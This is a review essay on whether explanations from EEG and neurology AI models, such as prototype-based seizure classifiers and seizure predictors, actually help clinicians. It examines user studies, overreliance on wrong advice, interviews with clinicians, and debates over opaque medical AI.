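*Improving Clinician Performance in Classifying EEG Patterns on the Ictal–Interictal Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes ProtoPMed-EEG, which sorts intensive care EEG into the same six classes as SPaRCNet. It has 45 prototypes, each a real recording that at least 20 experts had voted on. Thirty of them represent a single class, with five for each class. The other fifteen represent patterns that fall between two classes, with one for each pair, because many recordings don't clearly belong to one class.

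The comparison starts with SPaRCNet's own layers. An earlier preprint, *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2022), describes how the model runs those layers on each ten-second piece of a 50-second EEG sample and joins the five resulting sets of 255 numbers into a list of 1,275. Every prototype has a list of the same length, and the similarity of two recordings depends on the angle between their lists. On the published screen, a value of 1 would mean that the lists point in the same direction.

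Each prototype also has an "affinity" for each class, a number learned in training that sets how far a resemblance to that prototype raises or lowers the class's score. The model multiplies and adds:

class score = Σⱼ similarityⱼ × affinityⱼ

A last step turns the six scores into probabilities. For one recording that the model classified as lateralised periodic discharges, the screen shows these three prototypes:

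| Prototype | Similarity | Affinity for the class | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar | 0.911 | 0.430 | 0.392 |
| Second | 0.900 | 0.371 | 0.334 |
| Third | 0.760 | 0.548 | 0.417 |

The third prototype is clearly the least similar of the three, but it contributes most because its affinity is higher. A doctor who looked only at the closest match would miss the prototype that contributed most. The three contributions add up to 1.143, but the full score also includes the 42 prototypes not shown on the screen, some of which may have lowered it.

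Barnett and colleagues say that the explanation has perfect fidelity, meaning that it matches the model's calculation exactly. This is true of the multiplying and adding, but the explanation does little to clarify the similarity itself, because the 1,275 numbers behind it are as opaque as SPaRCNet's 255. The model may treat two recordings as similar because their discharges are equally far apart or equally tall, or because both patients were chewing. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that a clinician still has to infer how the model weighs such qualities. They suggest looking through other recordings that the model places close together, which a developer has time to do but an intensive care nurse probably doesn't.

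The design doesn't seem to reduce accuracy. Averaged over the classes, ProtoPMed-EEG had an AUROC of 0.91, against 0.89 for SPaRCNet. (The AUROC is the chance that the model scores a random example of a class above a random non-example.) Both versions of the paper report that this advantage is statistically significant, even when the researchers resampled whole patients instead of single recordings. But in the preprint's table, ProtoPMed-EEG had the higher overall AUROC in only 77% of those patient resamples, well short of the usual standard. It also uses 50 seconds of EEG, while SPaRCNet uses ten. It is safer to conclude that ProtoPMed-EEG is about as accurate as SPaRCNet than that it is more accurate. On recordings from a second hospital, ProtoPMed-EEG's AUROC was 0.85.

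### Eight readers and 100 recordings

Barnett and colleagues invited 13 people to test the system, and eight completed the study. They included a nurse, an EEG technician and doctors from fields such as neurology and dermatology, but no EEG specialists. After basic training, each person classified the same 100 recordings twice, two weeks apart, once with the model's help and once without, in a randomly assigned order. Nobody received feedback on their answers.

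Average accuracy was 47% without the model's help and 71% with it. All eight people improved, by between 11 and 39 percentage points. Practice explains little of this improvement. The five who began without help gained 27 points on average and the three who began with it gained 20, so the average gain is still 23.5 points when the two orders are weighted equally.

Users recognised 45% of seizures without help and 65% with it, a smaller absolute improvement than the headline suggests. Even with help, they missed about a third of seizures.

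Any two users agreed on 47% of recordings without the model and 62% with it. The higher agreement adds little to the accuracy result, because people who take the same advice will agree more often even if the advice is bad. Users also took longer with the model, about 32 seconds per recording instead of 25. It is hard to say how consistent the delay was, because the preprint gives the spread as ±3 seconds with the model and ±39 without, while the journal version gives ranges of 32–33 and 25–39 seconds.

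### Prediction or explanation?

The users saw a simpler screen than the one with the similarity scores. It showed the recording, one prototype with its class name, and a bar chart of the model's six probabilities. Nobody saw the bar chart without the prototype, so the 24 points measure the combined effect of both, and a bar chart from an accurate model might have produced most of them. Two users' comments offer some support for this. One praised the probabilities, while the other thought the system was weakest at finding a comparable EEG. The study also didn't test the sum of products, because the users never saw any similarities or affinities.

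The prototype could have helped by teaching people to recognise EEG patterns rather than by explaining the model's output. For someone who rarely reads EEG, a labelled example beside an unfamiliar trace is useful whether or not the model relied on it. All seven people who answered the final survey felt they had become better at identifying the patterns after the stage with the model. However, the three participants who started with the model later scored 49% unaided, hardly better than the 46% scored by the five who hadn't yet seen it. With so few people, this is only weak evidence that most of the benefit disappeared when they no longer had the model's help.

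The recordings were also easier than usual, because Barnett and colleagues chose ones on which experts largely agreed. This makes the scoring fair, but doctors most want advice on disputed recordings, where the model is probably also wrong more often.

The biggest gap is that the preprint's appendices don't separate users' answers on recordings the model got right from their answers on those it got wrong. The appendices list each user's accuracy and typical confusions, but not the model's own accuracy on the 100 recordings. Suppose the model was right on 80. A user who answered 70 of those and 1 of the other 20 correctly would score 71%, and so would a user who answered 56 of the 80 and 15 of the 20 correctly. The first user is copying the model, so only the second, who is checking it, would be much protection against a faulty decoder.

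*EpiScreen* (2026) goes a little further, though its model screens written health records for epilepsy rather than reading EEG. The model highlights the sentences that contributed most to its prediction. On 300 cases, the model alone was right 81.0% of the time and senior neurologists alone 81.7%, but neurologists who saw its output reached 89.3%. Copying the model would have given them only 81.0%, so they must have rejected some of its errors. The study doesn't show whether the highlighted sentences helped them do so, because it also lacked a group that saw only the predictions.

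### Do experts see the same resemblance?

A prototype is useful only to a reader who can see why the model rates it as similar. *This EEG Looks Like These EEGs* (Tang, Donnelly and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a model that detects interictal epileptiform discharges, the brief spikes between seizures that help doctors diagnose epilepsy. Even specialists find these spikes hard to identify, and the eight who labelled the dataset disagreed on about 81% of the samples.

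The ProtoEEG-kNN model treats every training sample as a prototype. It finds the ten samples most similar to a new one-second recording and outputs the average of their labels. Each label is the share of the eight specialists who saw a discharge in that sample. The calculation uses no affinities and weights all ten samples equally, so a doctor could check the arithmetic by hand.

Part of the similarity score is easier to understand too. It combines a comparison of learned features, which remain opaque, with ordinary measurements of each channel's range, variance and frequency content. To decide how much weight to give each channel, the model keeps that channel, replaces the rest with zeros, and checks how strongly an existing spike detector responds. Replacing channels with zeros raises the problem of flat-line inputs again.

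ProtoEEG-kNN was right on 81.2% of test samples, compared with 77.1% for the spike detector it was built from. Tang and colleagues then gave five experts 100 samples with clear discharges. For each one, the experts ranked four possible matches without knowing where they came from:

| Source of the match | How often experts ranked it first |
|---|---|
| ProtoEEG-kNN | 47.4% |
| Deep kNN, an earlier nearest-neighbour method | 37.0% |
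| A random sample with the same label | 10.4% |
| EEG-ProtoPNet, a version with learned prototypes | 5.2% |

EEG-ProtoPNet (last row) was 80.2% accurate, nearly as accurate as ProtoEEG-kNN, yet experts preferred a random sample with the right label to the match it had chosen. A model can evidently classify well using comparisons that make no sense to a neurologist. ProtoPMed-EEG also uses learned prototypes, but nobody has tested its matches in a blind ranking like this one. It may do better, because it compares different patterns over a much longer stretch of EEG.

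The ranking test measures plausibility. The experts made no diagnoses, and the samples all contained clear discharges, so the results don't show whether a poor match would help a doctor notice a wrong output. It might, because if the ten nearest cases look nothing like the patient's EEG, the doctor has a reason for doubt that a probability alone doesn't provide.

### Listening to newborns' EEG

Gomez-Quintana, O'Shea and colleagues (2022), in *A method for AI assisted human interpretation of neonatal EEG*, describe software that turns a newborn's EEG into sound and compresses an hour into about five seconds. A neural network estimates the probability of a seizure for each second of the recording, and the software slows the playback where that probability is high. The clinician, who is not shown the model's label, listens for the rising or falling rhythm of a seizure and decides whether one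 is present.

Twenty-three clinicians, mostly doctors experienced in treating newborns, listened to 79 recordings after five practice examples. Their majority vote correctly identified 42 of the 47 babies with seizures and 25 of the 32 without, a sensitivity of 0.89 and a specificity of 0.78. The network alone did not match that combination at any threshold. However, a vote of 23 people is more reliable than the judgment of the single listener a hospital would have at night.

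The clinicians never saw the network's label, so they couldn't copy it, but its errors still affected what they heard. The network's average seizure probability was 0.790 for the babies they correctly identified and 0.228 for the five they missed. The software played the missed seizures faster and more quietly, so there was less to hear. Those seizures were also much weaker electrically, which might have made them hard to hear at any speed. A comparison with constant-speed playback would separate the two causes, but the clinicians heard only the version guided by the network.

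Any tool that directs attention has this problem. Clinicians can reject a false alarm because the tool shows them that stretch of EEG. When the tool misses a seizure, they have no particular reason to look at the stretch that contains it, and an explanation attached to alarms can't help them find it.

### Sleep scorers with and without explanations

The study closest to a proper comparison comes from sleep medicine. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) studied eight professionals who mark arousals, brief sleep disturbances visible in the EEG. They worked without AI, with a "black-box" model that only suggested arousals, and with a "white-box" version that added explanations. They used the model either from the start or to check their own first pass.

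The white-box version showed the model's confidence at every moment, the threshold for a suggestion, and DeepLIFT scores for the ten most important channels. When scorers used the model to check their work, their median performance at finding individual arousals was about 30% better with the white box than with the black box. Using the model as a check took longer, and most scorers preferred to have its help from the start.

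That is the best evidence so far that explanations can improve the reading of a brain recording, but it has a serious weakness. Every white-box check used the same patient's night, and every black-box check used another patient's, so a difference between the patients could look like an effect of the explanation. Kraft and colleagues chose recordings on which the model performed similarly, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. The model found 95% of the arousals in the white-box recording and 85% in the black-box one.

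The other weakness is that each recording had been scored by only one expert, during routine care, and these scores served as the correct answers. Labels from the same source had trained the model, so a scorer who followed the model would tend to move towards the expert's scores. That would not necessarily make the scorer more accurate, because experts often disagree on these recordings. The scorers' unaided marks agreed only slightly better than chance (Krippendorff's α was 0.11, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

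By the clinical definition, an arousal must be visible in the EEG, but the chart of the model's most important channels ranked the pulse and the belts that measure breathing highest. The model may have learned that arousals often follow breathing problems, or the chart may be misleading, and a scorer has no way to tell which. Kraft and colleagues used random noise as the DeepLIFT reference for every channel, and they warn that this may distort some of the scores.

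The continuous confidence curve is probably more useful than the DeepLIFT scores for finding missed events. The DeepLIFT scores appeared only for arousals the model had suggested, but the curve ran through the whole night, so a scorer could notice a peak just below the threshold. The study can't separate the effects of the two because the white-box version always offered both.

A smaller exercise suggests that heatmaps can sometimes help experts recognise a failing model. *AI Generalisation Gap In Comorbid Sleep Disorder Staging* (2026) reports that a model trained on healthy sleepers identified sleep stages in stroke patients with only 55.1% accuracy. Medical experts inspected Grad-CAM heatmaps for four patients and found that the maps often highlighted movement, electrode faults and diffuse slow activity instead of the waveforms that define the stages. However, the model's failure was already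 clear from its accuracy. To show that experts can also detect failure from the maps, a study would need to have them judge maps of right and wrong outputs without knowing which were which.

### When the advice is wrong

Overreliance means following a model when one's own judgement would have been better. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) measured overreliance on a prototype model like those above, but one that used ultrasound images instead of EEG. Nine sonographers and a doctor estimated fetal age from 65 images, first alone, then with the model's prediction, and finally with the prediction plus matching images and heatmaps.

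The study counts a person as relying on the model if her new estimate is closer to the model's than her first one was. That is overreliance if the model's error was at least as large as the error in her first estimate. Ignoring a more accurate model is underreliance. The strength of the influence is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (first estimate − new estimate) / (first estimate − model's estimate)

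If she first estimates 200 days, the model predicts 180 and she changes her estimate to 187, the weight is 13/20, or 0.65. This was also the average weight in the prediction-only stage.

The prediction cut the average error from 23.5 days to 15.7. Adding the explanation reduced it to 14.3, but this further change was not statistically significant and could have come from practice, since everyone did the stages in the same order. The prediction alone accounted for about 85% of the total improvement. If ProtoPMed-EEG worked the same way, about 20 of its 24 points would have come from the bar chart. The tasks are too different for that to be more than a rough guess, but it is a good reason not to credit the prototypes with the gain.

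Individual results also varied widely around the average. With explanations, six people became more accurate, by up to 7.1 days, and four became less accurate, by up to 4.6 days. Neither experience nor prior attitude to AI predicted who would benefit. Underreliance was a bigger problem than overreliance. Participants ignored the model's better estimates more often than they followed its worse ones, even though its average error was only 9.4 days.

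The models' errors in these studies occurred naturally. Trials that deliberately include wrong advice are a harder test and show clear harm. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a study in which readers' median sensitivity fell by 32 percentage points when the AI wrongly marked nothing. Their eyes also settled on the images less often. The hurried playback in the neonatal study poses the same danger, except that the mammogram readers had the whole image in front of them.

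Explanations don't reliably prevent this harm. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes a trial in which systematically biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%. With explanations added, accuracy was 63.9%, which was not significantly higher and still below the unaided level. *Study*, a news article by Solan (2026), describes a separate randomised trial in which misleading AI explanations made junior medical students significantly less accurate, while correct explanations were not significantly better than none.

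Some results are more encouraging. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* compared AI with and without explanations for recognising genetic syndromes from faces. When the AI was wrong, participants' confidence fell by 0.154 with explanations and 0.056 without. A larger fall is desirable in these cases, but the uncertainty was large. A 2026 review, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, describes a study that mixed correct and incorrect recommendations and found that explanations improved clinicians' overall performance. But the review also lists it among three studies in which participants sometimes relied too much on the AI, particularly when explanations seemed very reassuring or time was short.

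These findings needn't conflict. An explanation of a wrong output may contain something a reader can recognise as wrong, such as a highlighted electrode fault, or it may make the wrong answer more persuasive. Prototypes can do either. When ProtoPMed-EEG mistakes a seizure for periodic discharges, it will show the doctor a good example of periodic discharges. A doctor who knows EEG well may notice how the example differs from the recording, but the resemblance may convince one who doesn't. The people who tested the system were not EEG specialists.

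### The trial EEG still lacks

A trial could settle much of this by comparing how clinicians read EEG unaided, with the model's prediction, and with both the prediction and its explanation. The model would have to be wrong on enough of the recordings for researchers to analyse those cases separately.

| | Reader alone | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | Baseline | Benefit of good advice | Benefit the explanation adds |
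| Model wrong | Baseline | Harm from bad advice | Harm the explanation adds or prevents |

Each reader would work in all three conditions, with different recordings in each, and the recordings would rotate across readers so that each appeared in every condition. This would avoid the sleep study's confounding of patient with condition. It would also measure how well readers do unaided on the recordings the model gets wrong, which may be hard for people too.

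The wrong advice should come from the model's real mistakes. If researchers instead swapped the label on a correct output, they would have to invent an explanation for it, and the trial would no longer test what the model produces. ProtoPMed-EEG's test set has 35,740 recordings, so there should be plenty of real mistakes. Researchers would include more mistakes than a random sample would contain, but not so many that readers stop trusting the model.

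These experiments would also need recordings with an agreed answer, which take effort to find. In *Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus*, five to seven experts read each of 604 EEGs and reached no consensus on 29. Only 22 of the rest contained seizures or status epilepticus, so a random sample would test mostly whether readers can recognise the absence of a seizure. Bad advice is also easier to spot on clear-cut recordings. A second set of disputed recordings, scored against the share of experts who voted for each class, would show how much overreliance increases when the reader is unsure.

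A fourth condition would test whether the content of the explanation matters. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, a 2026 study, did this by shuffling the reasons given for the AI's recommended doses without telling the clinicians. For a prototype model, the equivalent would be to show a random example of the predicted class, like the one the experts ranked in the spike study. If readers did just as well with the random example, the prototype would be serving as a textbook picture, which a hospital could provide in print instead.

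The results for right and wrong advice have to stay separate, because the balance between them depends on how often the model fails. Suppose an explanation raises readers' accuracy by 4 points when the model is right and lowers it by 12 when the model is wrong. If the model is wrong on a share e of recordings, the overall effect in points is

4 × (1 − e) − 12 × e = 4 − 16e

The explanation helps if the model is wrong less than 25% of the time and does harm if it is wrong more often. The same display could therefore help at the hospital where the model was trained and do harm at one with different patients and equipment. Missed seizures and false alarms would also need separate totals.

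Such a trial would need far more than eight readers, including both specialists and beginners. Recruiting them may be the hardest part. Kraft and colleagues report that many sleep experts declined to take part, mainly because they feared that AI would replace them or that their expertise would become public. But large trials are possible in neighbouring fields. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* randomised 72 physicians to test a prompt meant to discourage them from accepting a language model's advice uncritically. Each physician judged six written cases, whereas an EEG reader would have to work through dozens of recordings, preferably with as little time for each as on a night shift.

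## Interviews with clinicians and data scientists

Anyone who runs such a trial must first decide what the explanation should contain. Two research groups have asked potential users. One interviewed clinicians who work with closed-loop devices about what they would want to know. The other built seizure-prediction models and showed explanations of them to clinicians and data scientists. The groups reached quite different conclusions about what explanations are for.

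### What clinicians asked for

Schopp and colleagues, who proposed the idea of dual-layer opacity, interviewed 20 clinicians in Germany and Switzerland: 13 neurologists, five neurosurgeons and two psychiatrists. The interviews lasted 34 minutes on average and covered a system's training data, algorithm, output and screen design.

Nine of the 20 saw little value in technical details such as the type of algorithm or the number of layers. Six acknowledged that AI models are opaque but were open to using them. One thought that engineers need to understand the technology well, because someone has to repair it and decide when to retire it, but that having doctors check how a machine reached its result was overrated.

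They worried more about outputs, and eleven were most concerned about whether these would be safe, clinically relevant and good for the patient. Seven wanted defined safety limits, so that a device could not, for example, endanger a patient who was driving. Such limits don't require anyone to understand the decoder. A cap on stimulation strength, for instance, applies whatever the decoder outputs.

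The clinicians also wanted to know about the training data. Four doubted that datasets cover the full range of symptoms, which vary a lot between people with Parkinson's disease. Nine said that charts and summary statistics would help them understand the data and judge whether it represented their own patients. Three research-minded clinicians wanted access to the raw data, which manufacturers often withhold.

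Only three interviewees brought up formal explanation methods, such as feature rankings and counterfactuals, without prompting. Schopp and colleagues nevertheless recommend that developers adapt SHAP to these devices, partly because clinicians responded positively to such tools. Three people are weak support for that recommendation, although the others' not mentioning these methods in half an hour doesn't mean they rejected them.

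The sample was also unusual. Everyone in it had published in the field, and the researchers found them through publications, hospital websites, a registry of stimulation centres and referrals. Only two of the 26 women they contacted took part, compared with 17% of the men, which implies that they approached about 130 people to get 20 interviews. Those who agreed were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues, so a typical neurologist may care even less about algorithms.

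### The hormone that stood for a drug

One of the 20 had worked with a start-up on a model in which a hormone level was a statistically significant predictor. The data scientist liked this result, but the clinician called it "complete nonsense" because the hormone level was only a proxy for a drug that very sick patients received.

The model may still have made accurate predictions, since severe illness predicts many things. But it could fail at a hospital that prescribes the drug differently, and it would mislead anyone who thought the hormone was a cause of the outcome.

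The clinician could object only because the analysis had singled out the hormone. This is a good argument for feature rankings, even though few of the interviewees asked for them. The objection also depended on the input being one that a doctor could recognise. If the model had relied on an obscure combination of local field potentials, the clinician might have had nothing to object to.

Schopp and colleagues' interviewees tended to trust a system when its recommendations matched their clinical reasoning or "gut feeling". This habit would have protected them from the hormone model, but it also has a drawback, which a study from a neurological intensive care unit in Zurich shows more clearly. In *Solving the explainable AI conundrum by bridging clinicians’ needs and developers’ goals*, Bienefeld, Boss and colleagues (2023) followed 112 clinicians and developers during the design of a tool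 that predicts delayed cerebral ischaemia. In this condition, which can follow a burst aneurysm, the brain gets too little blood. The tool used laboratory results and clinical scores instead of EEG.

The developers added Shapley values to show what was raising or lowering a patient's risk at each moment. One senior doctor objected, "I am not a mathematician," and wanted to know what the team had done on the day the risk rose, whether the patient had developed the complication, and whether a particular drug would lower the risk. Another doctor noticed that a high white blood cell count had raised the risk score and wondered whether this was a random correlation. A third found it hard to trust a prediction that relied on creatinine, a measure of kidney function, because no published evidence linked it to the condition, but added that if the machine was right, they would have discovered a new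 biomarker.

The hormone and the creatinine both surprised a clinician, but surprise alone isn't enough to tell a misleading proxy from a discovery. Bienefeld and colleagues mention a sepsis warning system that had to delay its alerts until patients showed symptoms, because clinicians didn't trust them before then. The delay loses much of the benefit of an early warning.

The Zurich study covered one hospital and one tool, and only four of its 112 participants were developers, which weakens its contrast between how developers and clinicians think. But it shows why answers about hypothetical systems need caution. At the start, the clinicians agreed with the developers that explainability was important, but once they had a prototype in front of them, they found the Shapley values unhelpful. Schopp and colleagues' interviewees were mostly discussing a technology that, by their own account, clinics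 hardly use yet, so their preferences might also change once they try it.

### Three models that missed most seizures

Pinto, Batista and colleagues (2023), in *The goal of explaining black boxes in EEG seizure prediction*, built seizure prediction models for their interviewees to react to. They used scalp EEG from 40 people with drug-resistant temporal lobe epilepsy, recorded in hospital before possible surgery. For each person, they trained models on the first three seizures and tested them on the later ones, which totalled 104 across the group.

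They compared three kinds of model. The simplest was a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of features into a probability. The second was a vote among 15 support vector machines, classifiers that separate two groups of examples with a boundary. Both used features such as the power in each frequency band over five seconds. The third was a vote among three convolutional networks that took the cleaned EEG directly as input. Software smoothed each model's outputs into a running score from 0 to 1 and raised an alarm at 0.7. An alarm counted as a prediction only if it left the patient at least ten minutes to act.

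| Model | Average sensitivity | False alarms per hour | Patients with better-than-chance results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.40 | 5 of 40 |
| 15 support vector machines | 0.17 | 0.87 | 7 of 40 |
| 3 convolutional networks | 0.04 | 0.18 | 3 of 40 |

Pinto and colleagues acknowledge that none of these models is close to being usable. The results are poor but consistent with the group's earlier work. *Removing artefacts and periodically retraining improve performance of neural network-based seizure prediction models* lists average sensitivities from two of the group's previous studies, 0.38 in 19 patients and 0.16 in 93.

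The researchers picked patients with good and bad results and prepared several explanations for each, including SHAP values, plots of the running score and counterfactuals. They showed these to ten data scientists, revised them, and then showed them to ten clinicians (neurologists and EEG technicians).

No clinician complained that the support vector machines or networks were opaque. Clinicians and data scientists both spent much of the interviews discussing which features a model used, and the plots over time were the easiest explanation to follow. But the two groups meant different things by the period before a seizure. The data scientists defined it as the last 30 to 60 minutes, while clinicians often think of a rapid change that begins seconds beforehand. The researchers asked whether it was reassuring that the 15 support vector machines gave very similar scores. The data scientists were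 satisfied, but the clinicians disagreed among themselves and tended not to answer. Their reluctance seems reasonable, since all 15 machines had learned from the same three seizures and could make the same mistake.

### Patient 8902

The logistic regression worked very well for patient 8902, predicting both test seizures and raising only 0.11 false alarms an hour. But five of its seven features measured gamma activity, the fast rhythms above 30 Hz, and this made the clinicians suspicious. "Until proven otherwise, everything is an artefact," one said. Scalp electrodes pick up the brain's gamma activity poorly, and muscles produce plenty of electrical activity in the same range.

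Based on this suspicion, Pinto and colleagues hypothesised that the patient's muscles jerked in the period before a seizure and that the model was detecting the jerks. They had no video to check, so they retrained the model with one measure at a time: the power in a single frequency band, the total power, or the variance of the signal. Muscle artefacts appear mainly in the beta and gamma bands, so if the model depended on these artefacts, versions that used only slower rhythms should do much worse.

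Every version did about equally well on the first test seizure. On the second, most versions followed a similar course, but those that used delta, theta or total power would have raised more false alarms, and those that used gamma or alpha would have raised none. Pinto and colleagues rejected the muscle hypothesis and concluded that the patient's background EEG had changed as a whole before the seizures.

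The test makes it unlikely that the model needed muscle activity in the gamma band. It doesn't rule out movement, because a jerk can also tug on electrodes and wires, adding large, slow voltage changes. It also doesn't show that the change in the background EEG was related to the coming seizure. Sleep can alter the whole recording, as can reducing medication, which is common during monitoring before surgery. There were only two test seizures, and the researchers acknowledge that devising the test after seeing the results may have introduced bias. Video or electrodes over the muscles would be a better way to check for movement.

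Still, this kind of test is more informative than a persuasive story. The same patient's model raised a false alarm shortly after midnight, before the period defined as pre-seizure had begun. On the plot, the score kept climbing after the alarm and reached 1.0 before the seizure. All the interviewees accepted that the model might have detected a real change early. They may have been right, but the plot made an error look like a success without adding any evidence.

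The clinicians also suspected that the models might do better for patients whose seizures tended to happen at the same time of day, which led to a more useful check. Pinto and colleagues built a second algorithm that did not use the EEG and gave a warning around the hours of the patient's earlier seizures. They also rescored the logistic regression as a forecast of high-risk periods. The regression had a sensitivity of 0.29 with 1 hour 32 minutes under warning, compared with 0.15 and 2 hours 52 minutes for the second algorithm. The second algorithm could easily have done better, so the result is evidence that the EEG contributed something.

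### Why two kinds of explanation failed

Pinto and colleagues produced counterfactuals by looking for the smallest change in each feature that would have changed the prediction. Banks can use such explanations to tell a customer what would have secured a loan, and the customer may be able to act on them, but a patient can't decide to have less beta activity. The researchers think counterfactuals might be more useful for forecasts based on things a patient can control, such as sleep and medication.

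A counterfactual may still mislead. Bienefeld and colleagues point out that their tool would give a lower risk score if a user entered a lower creatinine level. A doctor might conclude that treating the patient's kidneys would prevent the complication, but the model had learned only correlations, which couldn't support that conclusion.

Pinto and colleagues used LIME to mark the stretches of EEG that had led the convolutional networks to a "pre-seizure" label. The clinicians saw no pattern in these stretches. They know what a seizure looks like, but they can't tell from the EEG that one is several minutes away, so they had no known pattern to look for. The researchers inferred that the networks did not analyse EEG the way a neurologist does.

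The networks may also have found nothing useful. They beat chance in only three patients, and they predicted no seizures for two of the three people whose networks the researchers chose to explain. LIME may instead have marked the wrong stretches of the signal. The clinicians' verdict doesn't show which of these possibilities is true, and a better display wouldn't have helped them tell.

### Explanations for users or for developers

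Schopp and colleagues conclude that developers should explain outputs in clinical terms that doctors can act on. Pinto and colleagues conclude that explanations should help developers improve the model. Researchers use an explanation to form a hypothesis about what the model is doing, then try to refute it. If they succeed, they revise the model or their assumptions. In Pinto and colleagues' view, trust comes from the hypotheses that survive these attempts.

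The two groups disagree partly because they had different uses in mind. In Parkinson's disease, a display could relate beta activity to stiffness, which a neurologist can examine. Seizure prediction has no equivalent, because nobody knows which EEG changes half an hour before a seizure matter. A fluent clinical explanation would have little evidence behind it, so Pinto and colleagues' approach is safer there. It also fits the hormone case, in which a clinician's objection was most useful to the people who could change the model. But a doctor on a night shift can't retrain the model. She needs to know the system's limits and whether someone has already done this testing.

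It therefore makes sense to give people different explanations according to their role. In their scoping review, Schopp and colleagues note that many current methods suit developers who want to improve a system and are not tailored to clinicians. Schopp, D’Imperio and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Meaningful Explainability for NeuroAI*, propose a design called NeuroXplain, which would add a dashboard to an existing research stimulator for Parkinson's disease:

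| Person | What NeuroXplain would provide |
|---|---|
| Clinician | Brain signals with their times, symptoms, current settings, and the expected benefits and side effects of a recommendation |
| Technician | A choice of models, their parameters, and a record of disagreements between clinician and AI |
| Patient | The status of the treatment in plain language, and a way to switch the device off |
| Regulator | Records of the model's performance, its training data and its recommendations |

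This is a proposal, illustrated with dummy data, and nobody has tested whether it helps. Clinicians would label recommendations "clinically plausible", "unclear" or "irrelevant", and the system would learn from these labels. This feedback could have removed the hormone from the start-up's model, but it could also teach a model to recommend only what doctors already expect. The software would also record a match whenever the clinician and the AI chose the same settings. If the clinician had copied the AI, the system would treat its own advice as expert confirmation. The record of disagreements looks more valuable, because it would give developers specific cases to investigate.

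### The comparison with unexplained treatments

Several of Schopp and colleagues' interviewees asked why AI should need an explanation when other treatments don't. Conventional deep brain stimulation helps people with Parkinson's disease, although nobody fully understands how, and two clinicians said doctors often set some stimulators by trial and error. In *Is accuracy enough?*, Dunker, Bergsjø and colleagues (2026) similarly compare AI to MRI scanners, which doctors trust without understanding the software that corrects the images. They also doubt that explanations from SHAP or LIME would mean much to clinicians or patients, though their survey of 64 staff and 129 patients in Norwegian clinical neurophysiology didn't test this.

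The best-known examples are drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still can't fully explain lithium, a common treatment for mood disorders. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* argues against straightforward uses of opaque AI but presents these examples as the best objection to its argument. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* adds that trials justify such treatments by showing they work, and that this kind of justification matters more to patients than an explanation.

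Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 papers on this debate and found no consensus. One reply in these papers is that drug trial results carry over to other hospitals better than a model's results do. In one case, a model that had outperformed eye specialists during development couldn't grade many images at a hospital in Thailand because of poor lighting. Blackman and Veerapen answer that this is a reason to disclose the training data and test models properly, and that an explainable model could have failed the same way.

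Another reply is that a doctor who prescribes lithium at least knows her own reasons. She might decide against it if the trials had included few people of her patient's age. Blackman and Veerapen respond that she could also compare her patient with the people in a model's training data. She would need access to that data, which many of Schopp and colleagues' interviewees wanted.

The comparison with drugs is convincing only for a decoder that has passed good trials. Pinto and colleagues' models would fail any such trial, and three of Schopp and colleagues' interviewees called AI in their own field "overhyped". The comparison with conventional deep brain stimulation is also incomplete. A doctor may not know why the pulses help, but she chose the settings and knows what they will be until the next visit. She may not know what a closed-loop device did yesterday unless it keeps a record.

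Good trial results might not persuade every doctor either. In a survey, Dunker and colleagues described a scenario in which a nurse technician used an AI that was as accurate as a physician to decide that a patient with suspected carpal tunnel syndrome, a trapped nerve in the wrist, didn't need to see a specialist. About a fifth of the 22 physicians surveyed distrusted the decision, and about another fifth were unsure. However, the scenario took a decision away from physicians, so they may have objected to that rather than to the AI.

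### What patients may be owed

Schopp and colleagues say of their own findings that even if good evidence and clear limits satisfy clinicians, patients may be entitled to more. This applies particularly to devices that act on a person's brain without anyone approving the action at the time.

*Ethics of AI in Medicine* describes the view of the philosophers Bjerring and Busch that a clinician who can't understand an AI's decision can't tell patients what they need to know to give informed consent. The usual answer is that consent has never required a patient to know how a treatment works, only its risks and benefits. Blackman and Veerapen add that people already consent to treatment for illnesses with no known cause. This is a good answer for someone deciding whether to have a stimulator implanted, but it is less satisfying for someone who wants to know why the device changed its stimulation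 on a particular afternoon.

A second argument, made in *“Just” accuracy?*, is that a fair procedure for allocating medical resources requires explainable AI, even though doctors can't always explain their treatments. Opponents in Blackman and Veerapen's review reply that fairness requires good reasons and a chance to challenge the decision, and that a hospital can often provide both without an explainable tool. For a disputed epilepsy diagnosis, a second specialist could review the stored recording. But if the decoder's output was the main reason for the diagnosis, the hospital can't give good reasons without knowing something about how the decoder produced that output.

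One of Schopp and colleagues' interviewees guessed that AI and its training data are irrelevant to 99.9% of patients. Neither Schopp and colleagues nor Pinto and colleagues interviewed patients, but half of the patients in the Norwegian survey worried that healthcare staff would not understand the AI well enough.

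## Patients and BCI users: understanding and correcting an output

The most detailed record of a user dealing with a decoder's mistakes comes from one man, known as T15, who has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses the body. Only practised interpreters can understand his speech. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) reports that he used an implanted speech BCI at home for more than 3,800 hours, to talk with his family and keep a full-time job. When he tries to speak, the decoded words appear on a screen. He can then correct the sentence, and he rates its accuracy by looking at a button.

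The decoder got 53.3% of T15's 183,060 sentences entirely right, and he corrected another 12.9%. He left 26.1% as "mostly correct" and rated the rest, about 8%, as incorrect. Nobody else could check these ratings, because only he knew what he had meant to say, but he estimated that he pressed the wrong rating button less than 1% of the time.

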